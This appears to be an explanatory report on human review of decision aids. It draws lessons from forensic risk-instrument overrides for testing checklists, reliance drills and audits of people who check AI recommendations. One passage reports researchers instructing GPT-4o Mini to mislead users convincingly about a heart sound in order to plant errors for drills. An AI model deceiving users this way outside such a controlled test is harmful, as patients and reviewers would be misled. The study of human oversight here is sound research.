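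Larger studies provide stronger evidence that overrides do harm. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* describes a study of 650 sex offenders released from Minnesota prisons in 2012. Staff there often overrode scores on the state's instrument, the MnSOST-3, and their judgement made prediction significantly worse. In-Mind also lists *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) among the studies in which overrides reduced accuracy.

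Frequent overrides are likely to fail because more than half of them must correct errors for accuracy to improve. Suppose an instrument predicts whether people will reoffend and classifies 70 of every 100 correctly, the middle of the 66–74% range that In-Mind gives for the best statistical models. An evaluator who overrides 33 of the 100 classifications must catch at least 17 of the 30 errors to improve accuracy. If she chooses at random, she will correct about 10 errors and introduce about 23.

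An evaluator who overrides 74 of the 100 classifications can't improve accuracy, because even if she finds all 30 mistakes, she also reverses 44 correct classifications. Real instruments usually have more than two categories, and moving someone by one category does less damage than reversing a prediction. But frequent overrides still improve accuracy only if the instrument is often wrong and evaluators can tell when.

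Upward overrides might still be worthwhile if missing a dangerous person is much worse than detaining a harmless one. An agency that holds this view could instead lower the high-risk threshold for everyone. That would make decisions more cautious without relying on each evaluator to decide who warrants it.

### Facts that no item covers

The best argument for overrides is that a fixed list can't include every important fact. Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured fixed rules, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In a risk assessment, a similar case might be a man with a high score who has since had a stroke and can no longer walk, or one with a low score who has described in detail whom he will attack on release.

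The argument works only if such facts are rare and decisive. If evaluators override a third of all scores, most of those overrides probably rest on weaker reasons, such as a man's manner in an interview or his lack of remorse. In-Mind describes a Dutch study in which 151 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists gave more weight to a lack of empathy for the victim than to some factors that better predict sexual reoffending. Research has not linked sexual reoffending to this lack of empathy, which many people find morally repugnant.

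Helmus argues in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* that evaluators should not override risk scales "under any circumstances". Helmus concedes that the scales omit some relevant factors and that evaluators sometimes still need professional judgement, but warns that considering more factors brings diminishing returns and can reduce accuracy. Helmus would stay close to the published estimates "in the absence of exceptional circumstances", which leaves some room for broken-leg exceptions, though Helmus would presumably want evaluators to describe such a fact separately and leave the score unchanged.

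Evaluators can also adjust for missing factors in a structured way. Storey and colleagues cite earlier research on supervising officers, in which unrestricted overrides slightly reduced accuracy but adjustments based on risk factors from another instrument improved it. Only 10 of the 30 overrides in their own study came with a completed assessment on a second instrument, so the kind of adjustment with some supporting evidence was in the minority.

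### Bias built into the items

Another argument for overrides is that the score may be unfair. Many instruments count earlier arrests and convictions, which depend on what the police do as well as what the person has done. *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Sreenivasan, DiCiro and colleagues, 2022) cites national surveys in which Black and white Americans were equally likely to use drugs, although police arrested Black people for drug crimes at more than five times the rate of other groups. Some instruments also count charges that prosecutors later dropped, so repeated police stops can raise a person's score without a conviction.

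Defenders of the instruments reply that criminal history does predict reoffending. Skeem and a colleague tested one instrument on 34,794 federal offenders under supervision and found that it predicted new arrests equally well for Black and white offenders. Black offenders scored slightly higher on average, which the researchers attributed to criminal history. Legal scholar Christopher Slobogin argues that a well-validated instrument is the fairest way to treat people of equal risk alike, even if it classifies more people of colour as high risk. He accepts that policing and prosecution can make the instruments less valid.

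This defence is weak because an instrument can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about behaviour. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police catch half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 10%. An instrument that rates people in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend will correctly predict the difference in arrests, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Vincent and Viljoen object that using such instruments confuses who is likely to do harm with who is likely to get caught. The federal study doesn't resolve this objection, because it also used arrests to measure reoffending.

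Sreenivasan and colleagues want evaluators to treat criminal history cautiously when assessing people from minority groups, but point out that evaluators may hesitate to override it for fear of seeming unscientific. They see professional-judgement instruments as one alternative, because these let evaluators consider the circumstances behind a record, but they don't claim that this solves the problem. An evaluator using the HCR-20, for example, may count a Black patient's distrust of clinicians against him when rating insight and response to treatment, although experience of racism can make that distrust reasonable.

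Unrestricted overrides are an unreliable way to correct bias in an instrument's items. Evaluators could use them to lower inflated scores, but in the study by Chappell and colleagues, Black youths were less likely to receive a reduction. Changing the instrument would address the bias more directly. Skeem and her colleague recommend using a broader range of risk factors that are less closely related to race than criminal history is.

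### Ignoring the score

Evaluators and officials don't need to override a score if they can decide without it. In-Mind cites a 2013 survey by Miller and Maloney of more than 1,000 American probation officers who used risk instruments. About 40% said they were unlikely to base their decisions or recommendations on the score.

Survey answers don't record what happened in each case. Some of these officers may have reached the decision the score supported, and some may have had good reasons to doubt the instrument. But 40% is a large share for a procedure meant to inform decisions.

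A disregarded score is also harder to detect than an override. An override usually leaves two risk levels on file, one from the score and one from the evaluator, and a supervisor can ask why they differ. When an officer ignores a score, the file may contain only a correctly completed form and a decision. Suppose an instrument would raise the accuracy of decisions from 60% to 70%, but officers ignore it in 40% of cases and remain 60% accurate in those cases. Overall accuracy will be 66%, although officers appear to have followed the procedure in every case.

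The people who receive a score can also disregard it. In-Mind describes the case of Thomas, a Dutchman convicted in 1993 of an arson in which nobody was hurt. Professionals considered him too dangerous to release, and he spent 15 years in confinement. A risk instrument would probably have rated him low risk, but the judges could still have ordered the same treatment.

### What evaluators do about their own bias

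Many evaluators know that bias affects their field, but their ideas about how to resist it are doubtful. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, evaluators surveyed named willpower and introspection as possible remedies, and saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. After the allegiance experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older and younger experts suspected each other.

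Palo Alto University's *Ignorance is Not Always Bliss* summarises a survey of 110 Dutch practitioners by Kamorowski and colleagues. Unlike the earlier surveys, this one found no sign that respondents thought themselves less biased than their colleagues. They rated structured instruments as the most effective protection against bias, but about 72% also thought that consciously trying to set aside prior beliefs would help. This is unlikely to be enough, because people often don't notice what influences them. Practitioners elsewhere had suggested 25 strategies, including consulting colleagues and taking careful notes. Kamorowski and colleagues conclude that "very few strategies to mitigate bias have been empirically tested".

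Researchers have tested a few of these ideas on a related task, judging whether a witness's account is credible. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues in which letters from the defence or the prosecution biased the judgements of people acting as experts. Asking participants to consider evidence on both sides did not reduce the bias, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios. Arbiyah and colleagues then presented an alternative scenario before people read the case. They found only a very small effect on judgements of guilt, and only after combining two experiments.

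Otzipka and Volbert tested a more demanding procedure, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which was developed for intelligence analysts. Their 159 participants, all psychologists or psychology students with relevant knowledge, read about an alleged case of child sexual abuse in the role of expert for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. About half used the procedure. They listed the relevant evidence and marked whether each piece fitted each of three explanations: the account was true, a deliberate lie or the result of suggestion. They then removed any evidence that fitted all three equally, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it.

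The table shows how much more the victim's side favoured the allegation than the defence side did, calculated from the published averages. The evidence score ranges from −1 (all the evidence a participant found most important favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the victim's side).

| Difference between the two sides | Usual approach | Competing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility rating (0 to 100) | 6.1 points | 7.8 points |
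| Evidence score (−1 to +1) | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Across both methods, the two sides differed significantly in the evidence they emphasised but not in their credibility ratings. The procedure did not significantly change either difference, and both were slightly larger with it. The experiment could have missed a small benefit. The comparison group was also instructed to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the experiment tested whether adding structure to those instructions helps.

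The procedure may have failed because participants chose which evidence to enter and how to mark it. Someone inclined towards the defence could therefore fill the table with reasons to doubt the child. Evaluators have similar freedom when they rate the items on a professional-judgement instrument.

Another approach is to withhold information that might bias evaluators. In-Mind suggests limiting what they know about who requested the assessment. This is a more promising remedy for allegiance than introspection, because experts can't favour the side paying them if they don't know which side that is, but none of the experiments described here tested it. It would not remove the effect of an evaluator's attitudes toward offenders.

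## Testing an aid before and after it is put into use

A probation officer can complete a risk instrument correctly and then ignore the score, so a completed form doesn't show whether the aid affected the decision. An organisation needs to test an aid in a trial before adopting it, and keep checking afterwards that reviewers catch errors. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a checklist helps its loan officers review an AI's credit recommendations.

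### Which groups to compare

The bank could randomly assign its officers to four groups and have all of them decide the same past applications, for which it knows the right answers. Random assignment matters because officers who volunteer to use a checklist may already be more careful than their colleagues. The results in this table are invented.

| Share of decisions that were right | No checklist | Checklist |
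|---|---|---|
| No AI recommendations | 80% | 84% |
| AI recommendations | 86% | 88% |

Among officers who saw the AI's recommendations, the checklist raised accuracy from 86% to 88%. Without a group that saw the recommendations but had no checklist, the bank could only have compared the 88% with the accuracy of officers' earlier decisions, and any difference might have come from easier applications or a better version of the AI.

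The scores of the officers who had neither the AI nor the checklist show whether the AI's advice is worth having. If those officers had scored 90%, the bank would have done better to remove the AI than to add a checklist.

The checklist added four points for officers who worked without the AI, but only two for officers who had AI advice. It therefore seems to make officers better at judging applications in general, and there is no sign that it helps them resist wrong advice in particular.

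The bank should also measure how often the AI is right by itself, which requires no participants. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI. If the AI is right on 90% of the applications, even the officers who scored 88% did worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation.

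A checklist also slows people down, and in the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason a ten-second wait was enough to reduce overreliance. A fifth group that only waits for as long as the checklist takes would show whether the checklist's items reduce overreliance more than the delay alone does.

### Using errors like the real ones

The overreliance rate in a trial depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Depending on the task, researchers who had used only one could have concluded that people almost never catch the agent's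 mistakes or that they usually do.

Errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot than those the AI makes. The bank can avoid this problem by running the AI on old applications and using a representative sample of the recommendations it gets wrong.

Researchers can sometimes study real errors in the workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-maltreatment hotline whose software had shown staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But researchers don't control how many real errors occur or which cases they affect, so they can't use these errors to compare staff with and without an aid unless the organisation was testing an aid when they occurred.

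### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Before the trial starts, the bank should write down which outcomes it will judge the checklist by. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and the checklist affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), for example, researchers registered their predictions in advance. They expected people to use an AI less after seeing more of its errors, and to be put off more by errors on easy tasks than by errors on hard ones.

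Evaluators should mainly measure the overreliance and underreliance rates in each group, and should specify the smallest improvement that would justify the extra time. Speed and confidence are poor substitutes for these rates. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a defect.

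### Why laboratory error rates mislead

The physician trials planted errors in half of the AI's recommendations, and the mammography experiment planted them in 12 of the last 40. Rates this high are convenient because every participant sees several errors in one session. But a system in everyday use may be wrong only a few times in a hundred, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

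The clearest evidence comes from visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Their targets are rarer than those in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America.

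Reviewing an AI's recommendations differs from searching a suitcase for a weapon, because the reviewer is given an answer to accept or reject. But studies of automation have found similar results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected fewer of a system's failures when it was more reliable. Even when the system was unreliable, they did worse than people who worked without it.

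Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

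The same paper reports a field experiment that is relevant to how to plant errors. On a commercial labelling platform, 290 people classified images of cells as cancerous or not. A third of the images were test items, and people learned the right answer after each one. Cancerous cells made up a fifth of the test items for one group and half for the other, but a fifth of the ordinary images for both. On the ordinary images, the second group missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms.

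Planting many errors in a trial can change the behaviour the trial is supposed to measure. Participants who see the AI fail on every third case will probably become more suspicious than real users, so they may overrely less and underrely more. But underreliance may persist even when the AI is good. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as the improvement warrants.

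### How many cases a field test needs

Testing the checklist on live applications would give the bank a realistic AI error rate, but very few errors with which to measure overreliance. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, it will make about 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000 applications. If officers accept 14 of those, the overreliance rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%.

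The bank needs about 93 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a large effect, such as the checklist cutting the overreliance rate from 70% to 50%.

| How often the AI is wrong | Errors in 1,000 cases | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 310 |
| 10% | 100 | 930 |
| 2% | 20 | 4,650 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 18,600 |

A real trial would need more cases than this, because the calculation treats every decision as independent, and decisions by the same officer tend to be alike. Someone would also have to establish the right decision on every application independently, or the bank wouldn't know which recommendations were wrong.

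Even a trial with 4,650 applications per group might be too small to show whether decisions improve overall. Under the break-even rule, a 0.4-point rise in underreliance cancels out a 20-point fall in overreliance when the AI is right 98% of the time and all errors are equally serious. If officers normally reject about 5% of correct recommendations, this trial could measure the change in underreliance only to within about 0.9 points.

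The bank could run two tests. A laboratory trial with planted errors would estimate the effect on overreliance from a few hundred cases. The errors would preferably come after a long run of correct recommendations, so that participants don't expect them. A field trial would include thousands of correct recommendations, so it would be better for measuring underreliance and the time the checklist takes.

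Most research does not test algorithmic assistance in real use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such assistance, and 206 of them used laboratory tasks or written scenarios. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on mostly artificial tasks and indirect measures.

### How behaviour changes over a long series of cases

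Participants in these experiments often make dozens of similar decisions in one sitting, which could make them careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 people who read 50 short biographies and chose the occupation of the person described from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography. The researchers arranged the biographies in ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction, to track overreliance over time.

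Overreliance generally rose as the series went on. Among people who did all 50 tasks in one session, it started at about 45% and rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block. When this group worked without explanations of the AI's predictions, their average time per task fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10.

A one-step experiment with a long series may therefore find more overreliance than a short one would. But the results don't show that fatigue was the cause, because people may have come to trust the AI more. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do each block in a separate session, at least an hour apart. This did not clearly reduce overreliance, and participants complained about the number of sessions. Each combination of schedule and explanations had only about 12 participants.

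Experience can also have the opposite effect. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Either the feedback or the practice could explain the improvement.

### Measuring the effects of repeated use

Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed examined how effects change with repeated exposure. They recommend estimating four effects. Their paper is about giving people an algorithm's recommendations, but the same comparisons work for an aid. Suppose all the bank's officers see the AI's recommendations, and in week 10 their accuracy depends on their history with the checklist:

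| History with the checklist | Right decisions in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 86% |
| Had it for the first time in week 10 | 91% |
| Had it every week since week 1 | 88% |
| Had it until week 9, then lost it | 87% |

- The global effect compares officers who have always had the checklist with those who never have. Here it is 88 − 86, or +2 points.
- The immediate effect compares officers using it for the first time with those who have never had it: 91 − 86, or +5 points.
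- The habituation effect compares officers who have always had it with first-time users: 88 − 91, or −3 points.
- The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost it with those who never had it: 87 − 86, or +1 point.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, the checklist works well at first and then loses more than half of its benefit, which readers couldn't tell from the global effect alone. The officers may have started ticking boxes without looking. For cases like this, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training, or offering help only on the decisions where it is most useful. They also recommend interviews to find out why people changed, because the numbers measure only the change itself.

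If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people need practice with the aid before they use it on real cases. A negative skilling effect means people have become worse at working without the aid. In the example, the skilling effect is slightly positive, perhaps because some officers still check the items from memory.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. Some reviewers have the aid throughout, some never have it, some start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. In every period after the first, researchers can compare new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the aid and people who have never had it. The paper also gives formulas for how many reviewers to put in each group.

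This design needs many people because only a few start or stop in any one period. A bank with 40 officers would do better with a parallel design, in which half have the checklist throughout and half never do. Wang and Baiocchi agree that this is more efficient for estimating the global effect, although it can't measure the other three. If officers in the same branch are likely to discuss the checklist, the bank should assign whole branches instead of individuals.

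Some trials randomise each decision, so the same person has help on some cases and not on others. This biases the estimate when earlier exposure affects later decisions. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time in a task with two possible answers. People who always see its recommendations gradually become 20 points more likely to follow them, but people in a trial that shows recommendations on half the cases become only 10 points more likely. Each additional point of agreement with the AI raises accuracy by 0.8 points (0.9 − 0.1), so the trial understates the AI's long-run benefit by about 8 points.

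Randomising each decision can still be better for a small trial, because its estimates vary less. Wang and Baiocchi simulated a habit of this strength and found that the stepped design estimated the global effect more accurately only with about 175 or more decision-makers. When the habit was half as strong, the threshold was about 833.

### Reliance drills

After adopting an aid, an organisation can keep testing its reviewers by planting errors in the AI recommendations they check during ordinary work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. A reviewer who reports the error passes, and one who accepts it may be relying on the AI too much.

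They define overreliance more narrowly than usual, as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that one would solve more effectively alone. By this definition, a doctor who accepts a wrong dose is not overreliant if she would have chosen the same dose herself. Accepting a planted error in a drill doesn't show what she would have done alone, so the organisation has to plant errors that a competent person would normally catch.

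Testers can produce such errors by instructing the AI to make them. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user convincingly about which heart condition causes a particular heart sound, and it named the wrong one. Without that instruction, it typically gave the right answer. This method takes little effort, but it tests reviewers on mistakes the system might not make by itself.

Their main example is a practice where doctors check AI-drafted emails to patients. About one draft in 1,000 would contain a small but medically important mistake. A planted mistake could harm a real patient, so the practice would need several safeguards:

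- The email system blocks sending during a drill. An earlier draft by Hunter and colleagues suggests also alerting the doctor to the mistake as soon as they try to send it.
- Doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply.
- Someone checks afterwards for any harm, including anxiety among staff who worry about being tricked.
- A debriefing explains the purpose of the drill, so that doctors don't start rejecting good drafts or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.

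Hunter and colleagues think live drills are too dangerous in some settings, such as the command and control of nuclear weapons, and that staff there should drill only in a separate training environment.

If one draft in 1,000 were a drill, a doctor who checks 20 drafts a day would get about five drills a year, too few to show much about that doctor. Even a doctor who catches 80% of errors would miss at least one of the five about two thirds of the time. A group of 100 doctors would get about 500 drills a year, enough to estimate the group's overreliance rate to within about four percentage points. The results are therefore more useful for judging an aid or a department than for disciplining a doctor.

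More frequent drills would give more data but might also make doctors unusually alert, as the balanced test items did for people labelling cells, which could help if it lasted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each case twice.

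Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. In the programming experiment, some of the agent's code failed the automatic checks, which made the mistake obvious. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of hidden defects before an obvious failure (39%) as after one (40%).

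Hunter and colleagues recommend making drills standard practice but had not yet tested them. They propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills, in which errors are planted and feedback follows. A possible fourth group would see the same errors without feedback. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether people learn from the feedback or just from seeing the errors.

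### Completed forms and override rates

Drills and audits take effort, so an organisation may prefer to monitor an aid with records it already has. The simplest measure is the share of checklists that reviewers complete, but if completion is mandatory, this figure will move towards 100% whether or not reviewers look at the evidence.

Records of activity can also mislead. In the programming experiment, participants spent about 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, and about 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about it, but a manager who looked only at keystrokes could mistake this for idleness. Time on the task seems more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference may be the time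 the repair took.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate can come from reviewers who approve almost everything automatically or from careful reviewers of a very accurate system. If two reviewers each decide 1,000 cases and both override 2% of the recommendations, you can't tell from the rate alone whether either of them reviewed the cases carefully.

| | Vigilant reviewer, good AI | Inattentive reviewer, poor AI |
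|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 18 | 16 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 2 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Overreliance rate | 10% | 92% |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 188 |

In general, if the AI is right in a share p of cases:

override rate = (1 − p) × (share of wrong recommendations rejected) + p × (share of right recommendations rejected)

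The override rate alone isn't enough to determine the three quantities on the right. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If it falls from 10% to 2% after an upgrade, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. If it rises after the bank introduces a checklist, officers may be catching more errors or rejecting more good recommendations.

A small audit of accepted recommendations would distinguish the two reviewers. Each accepted 980 recommendations, of which 2 were wrong for the vigilant reviewer and 184 for the inattentive one. A random sample of 50 would contain about nine errors for the inattentive reviewer and would have a 90% chance of containing none for the vigilant one. The auditors should decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, or they may accept the same errors.

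## What the evidence implies for procedures of human oversight

An audit may show that a bank's loan officers accept too many of the AI's mistakes, and the bank then has to decide how to change its review procedure. Forensic psychologists have spent decades giving fixed procedures to fallible evaluators, and their results suggest an argument about AI review:

1. Structure improves judgement.
2. Evaluators' standing attitudes still have some influence on structured judgements.
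3. Attitudes toward AI affect how people review its recommendations, much as attitudes toward offenders affect risk ratings.
4. A checklist alone will therefore not neutralise reviewers' attitudes to AI.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a checklist for reviewing AI works much like a risk instrument. The claim that structure improves judgement only explains why a bank would want a checklist, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

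### How far the comparison with risk instruments holds

In direct comparisons, total scores on risk instruments predict reoffending more accurately than unstructured judgement. But adding up a total takes part of the decision away from the evaluator. The evidence is much weaker for aids that leave the whole decision to the person, as a checklist for loan officers normally does. In the SLOW trial, a checklist for diagnosis did not improve accuracy.

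The main evidence that people's attitudes still affect their judgments when they use a structured aid comes from a study of 54 HCR-20 users, whose ratings correlated with their attitudes toward offenders. A correlation in such a small group supports little more than the claim that attitudes have some influence.

The comparison is weakest for attitudes toward AI. A psychologist's attitude toward offenders is about the person she is assessing. For a loan officer, the equivalent is her attitude toward applicants, such as a dislike of lending to the self-employed. The loan officer's attitude toward AI is about the source of the advice, so it is more like a probation officer's opinion of the risk instrument.

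A checklist can't do much about overreliance on AI if it ends before the loan officer has to weigh the recommendation against her own findings. If an item asks what the applicant earned last month, an officer who dislikes lending to the self-employed may interpret an irregular income harshly. Her trust in AI has little effect on her answer, at least if she hasn't seen the recommendation yet. That trust matters later, when the recommendation contradicts what she found and she has to decide which to believe.

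### Attitudes to AI among 2,784 reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that attitudes to AI affect reviews. In the study, 2,784 online workers in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, imitating mistakes a language model had made in earlier work.

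Everyone reviewed ten tables. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The AI's first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- People who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or only had to mark it as wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of them.

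Some participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. The researchers left this interval and presented the task as unrelated to the survey so that the questions wouldn't influence the reviews. Only 1,230 of the 3,187 people surveyed completed the task, so the researchers recruited others who hadn't taken the survey. As a result, more than half of the participants had no attitude score.

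People with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference.

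Suspicion was usually right in this experiment because the AI was wrong in four of the seven cases that counted. If a reviewer became 10 percentage points more likely to reject every figure, whether right or wrong, her accuracy would rise by 1.4 points in this experiment but fall by 8 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time. A bank therefore shouldn't conclude from these results that it needs to hire sceptics.

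The experiment also can't show that attitudes caused the difference in accuracy. No group did the task without the AI's figures, so the sceptics may already have been better at reading tables. But people who read tables well should accept fewer wrong figures and also reject fewer correct ones. The sceptics rejected more correct ones, probably at least in part because they were harder to convince.

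Knowledge mattered for catching errors, as did attitudes. Participants caught 82% of the errors with mistyped digits and about 77% of those with figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules appeared in a short numbered list at the bottom of every screen.

That list is close to a checklist, and attitudes still predicted performance among people who could see it. This weakly supports the conclusion that a checklist alone will not stop attitudes to AI from affecting performance. The support is weak because nobody had to work through the list and every group had it. A proper test would measure reviewers' attitudes, randomly assign them to work with or without a checklist, and use an AI about as accurate as the one they will review in practice.

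### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to choose answers that bring fewer follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues expected and found a similar tendency in people reviewing AI output. Participants who had to enter a correction whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures rejected fewer than those who only had to mark the figure as wrong.

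The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* mentions that these participants accepted more wrong figures, but omits that they also rejected fewer right ones and that their accuracy didn't suffer. Raw accuracy was 68% with the requirement to supply a better figure and 66% without it, and the statistical model found no significant difference. The requirement may have prevented some mistaken rejections, because a person who searches the table for a better figure may discover that the AI was right. The requirement might look even better with a more accurate AI, because there would be more right figures that people could mistakenly reject.

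A rule that demands written reasons only for disagreement has a similar effect on incentives. Suppose there are two possible answers. Let w be a loan officer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, v the value she places on a right decision and c the cost of writing the reasons, with v and c both in minutes of her time. Rejecting is worth wv − c to her and accepting is worth (1 − w)v, so she rejects only if

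w > ½ + c / (2v)

Suppose a bank requires a reviewer to write down her reasons only when she overrides the AI. If a right decision is worth 20 minutes of her time and the reasons take eight minutes to write, she has to be more than 70% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding it is worthwhile. If she is 60% sure, she will accept a recommendation that she thinks is probably mistaken. When the bank requires the same reasons for either choice, the threshold falls to 50%, because both choices take the same extra time.

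Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave like their participants if rejecting a recommendation required extra paperwork, but nobody in their experiment had to justify anything. They also suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct the cases the first group flags. The person deciding whether to reject a recommendation would then have no extra work to avoid.

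### Fewer overrides or better ones

Research on risk instruments gives a reason to keep it difficult for people to reject a recommendation. Overriding risk scores generally did not improve predictions or made them worse, so Helmus wants evaluators to leave the scores unchanged. Human oversight of AI, however, depends on people overriding the system when it is wrong.

The two positions can be reconciled. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about which recommendations they override as the AI improves.

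| AI is right in | Wrong recommendations overall | How many times likelier than average an overridden recommendation must be to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 40% | More than 1.25 times |
| 90% of cases | 10% | More than 5 times |
| 98% of cases | 2% | More than 25 times |

Evaluators have struggled with a fairly easy version of this test. If an instrument misclassifies 30 of every 100 people, evaluators' overrides need to fall on errors only about 1.7 times as often as random overrides would to pass. Many of their overrides probably rest on weak impressions.

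A loan officer may have good grounds to override the AI, such as a bank statement showing that it read a monthly income as an annual one. This is much like Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. An override policy could ask officers to name the fact that the AI lacked or misread. This would allow the overrides that AI oversight needs while discouraging the kind that risk researchers warn about. The policy would still fail when an officer has a sound suspicion but can't point to a single fact. It should not require a long explanation.

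### Automating some cases outright

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, question whether people should review every case. They studied fact-checking, where an AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true. They assume that the estimates are calibrated, which means that about 90% of the statements given a probability of 90% really are true. Following the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing the estimate x, the AI should decide alone wherever

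V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

In the first stage of an online experiment, when the AI gave a confident estimate of whether a statement was true, people who saw the estimate did worse than they would have by following it. They gave it too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own judgement rather than because they underrated the AI. Seeing a confident estimate also made them put in less effort, but this had little effect on their accuracy.

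The second stage compared five designs, and the researchers' predictions for each were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate on those cases made no significant difference. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimate helped, and a three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability.

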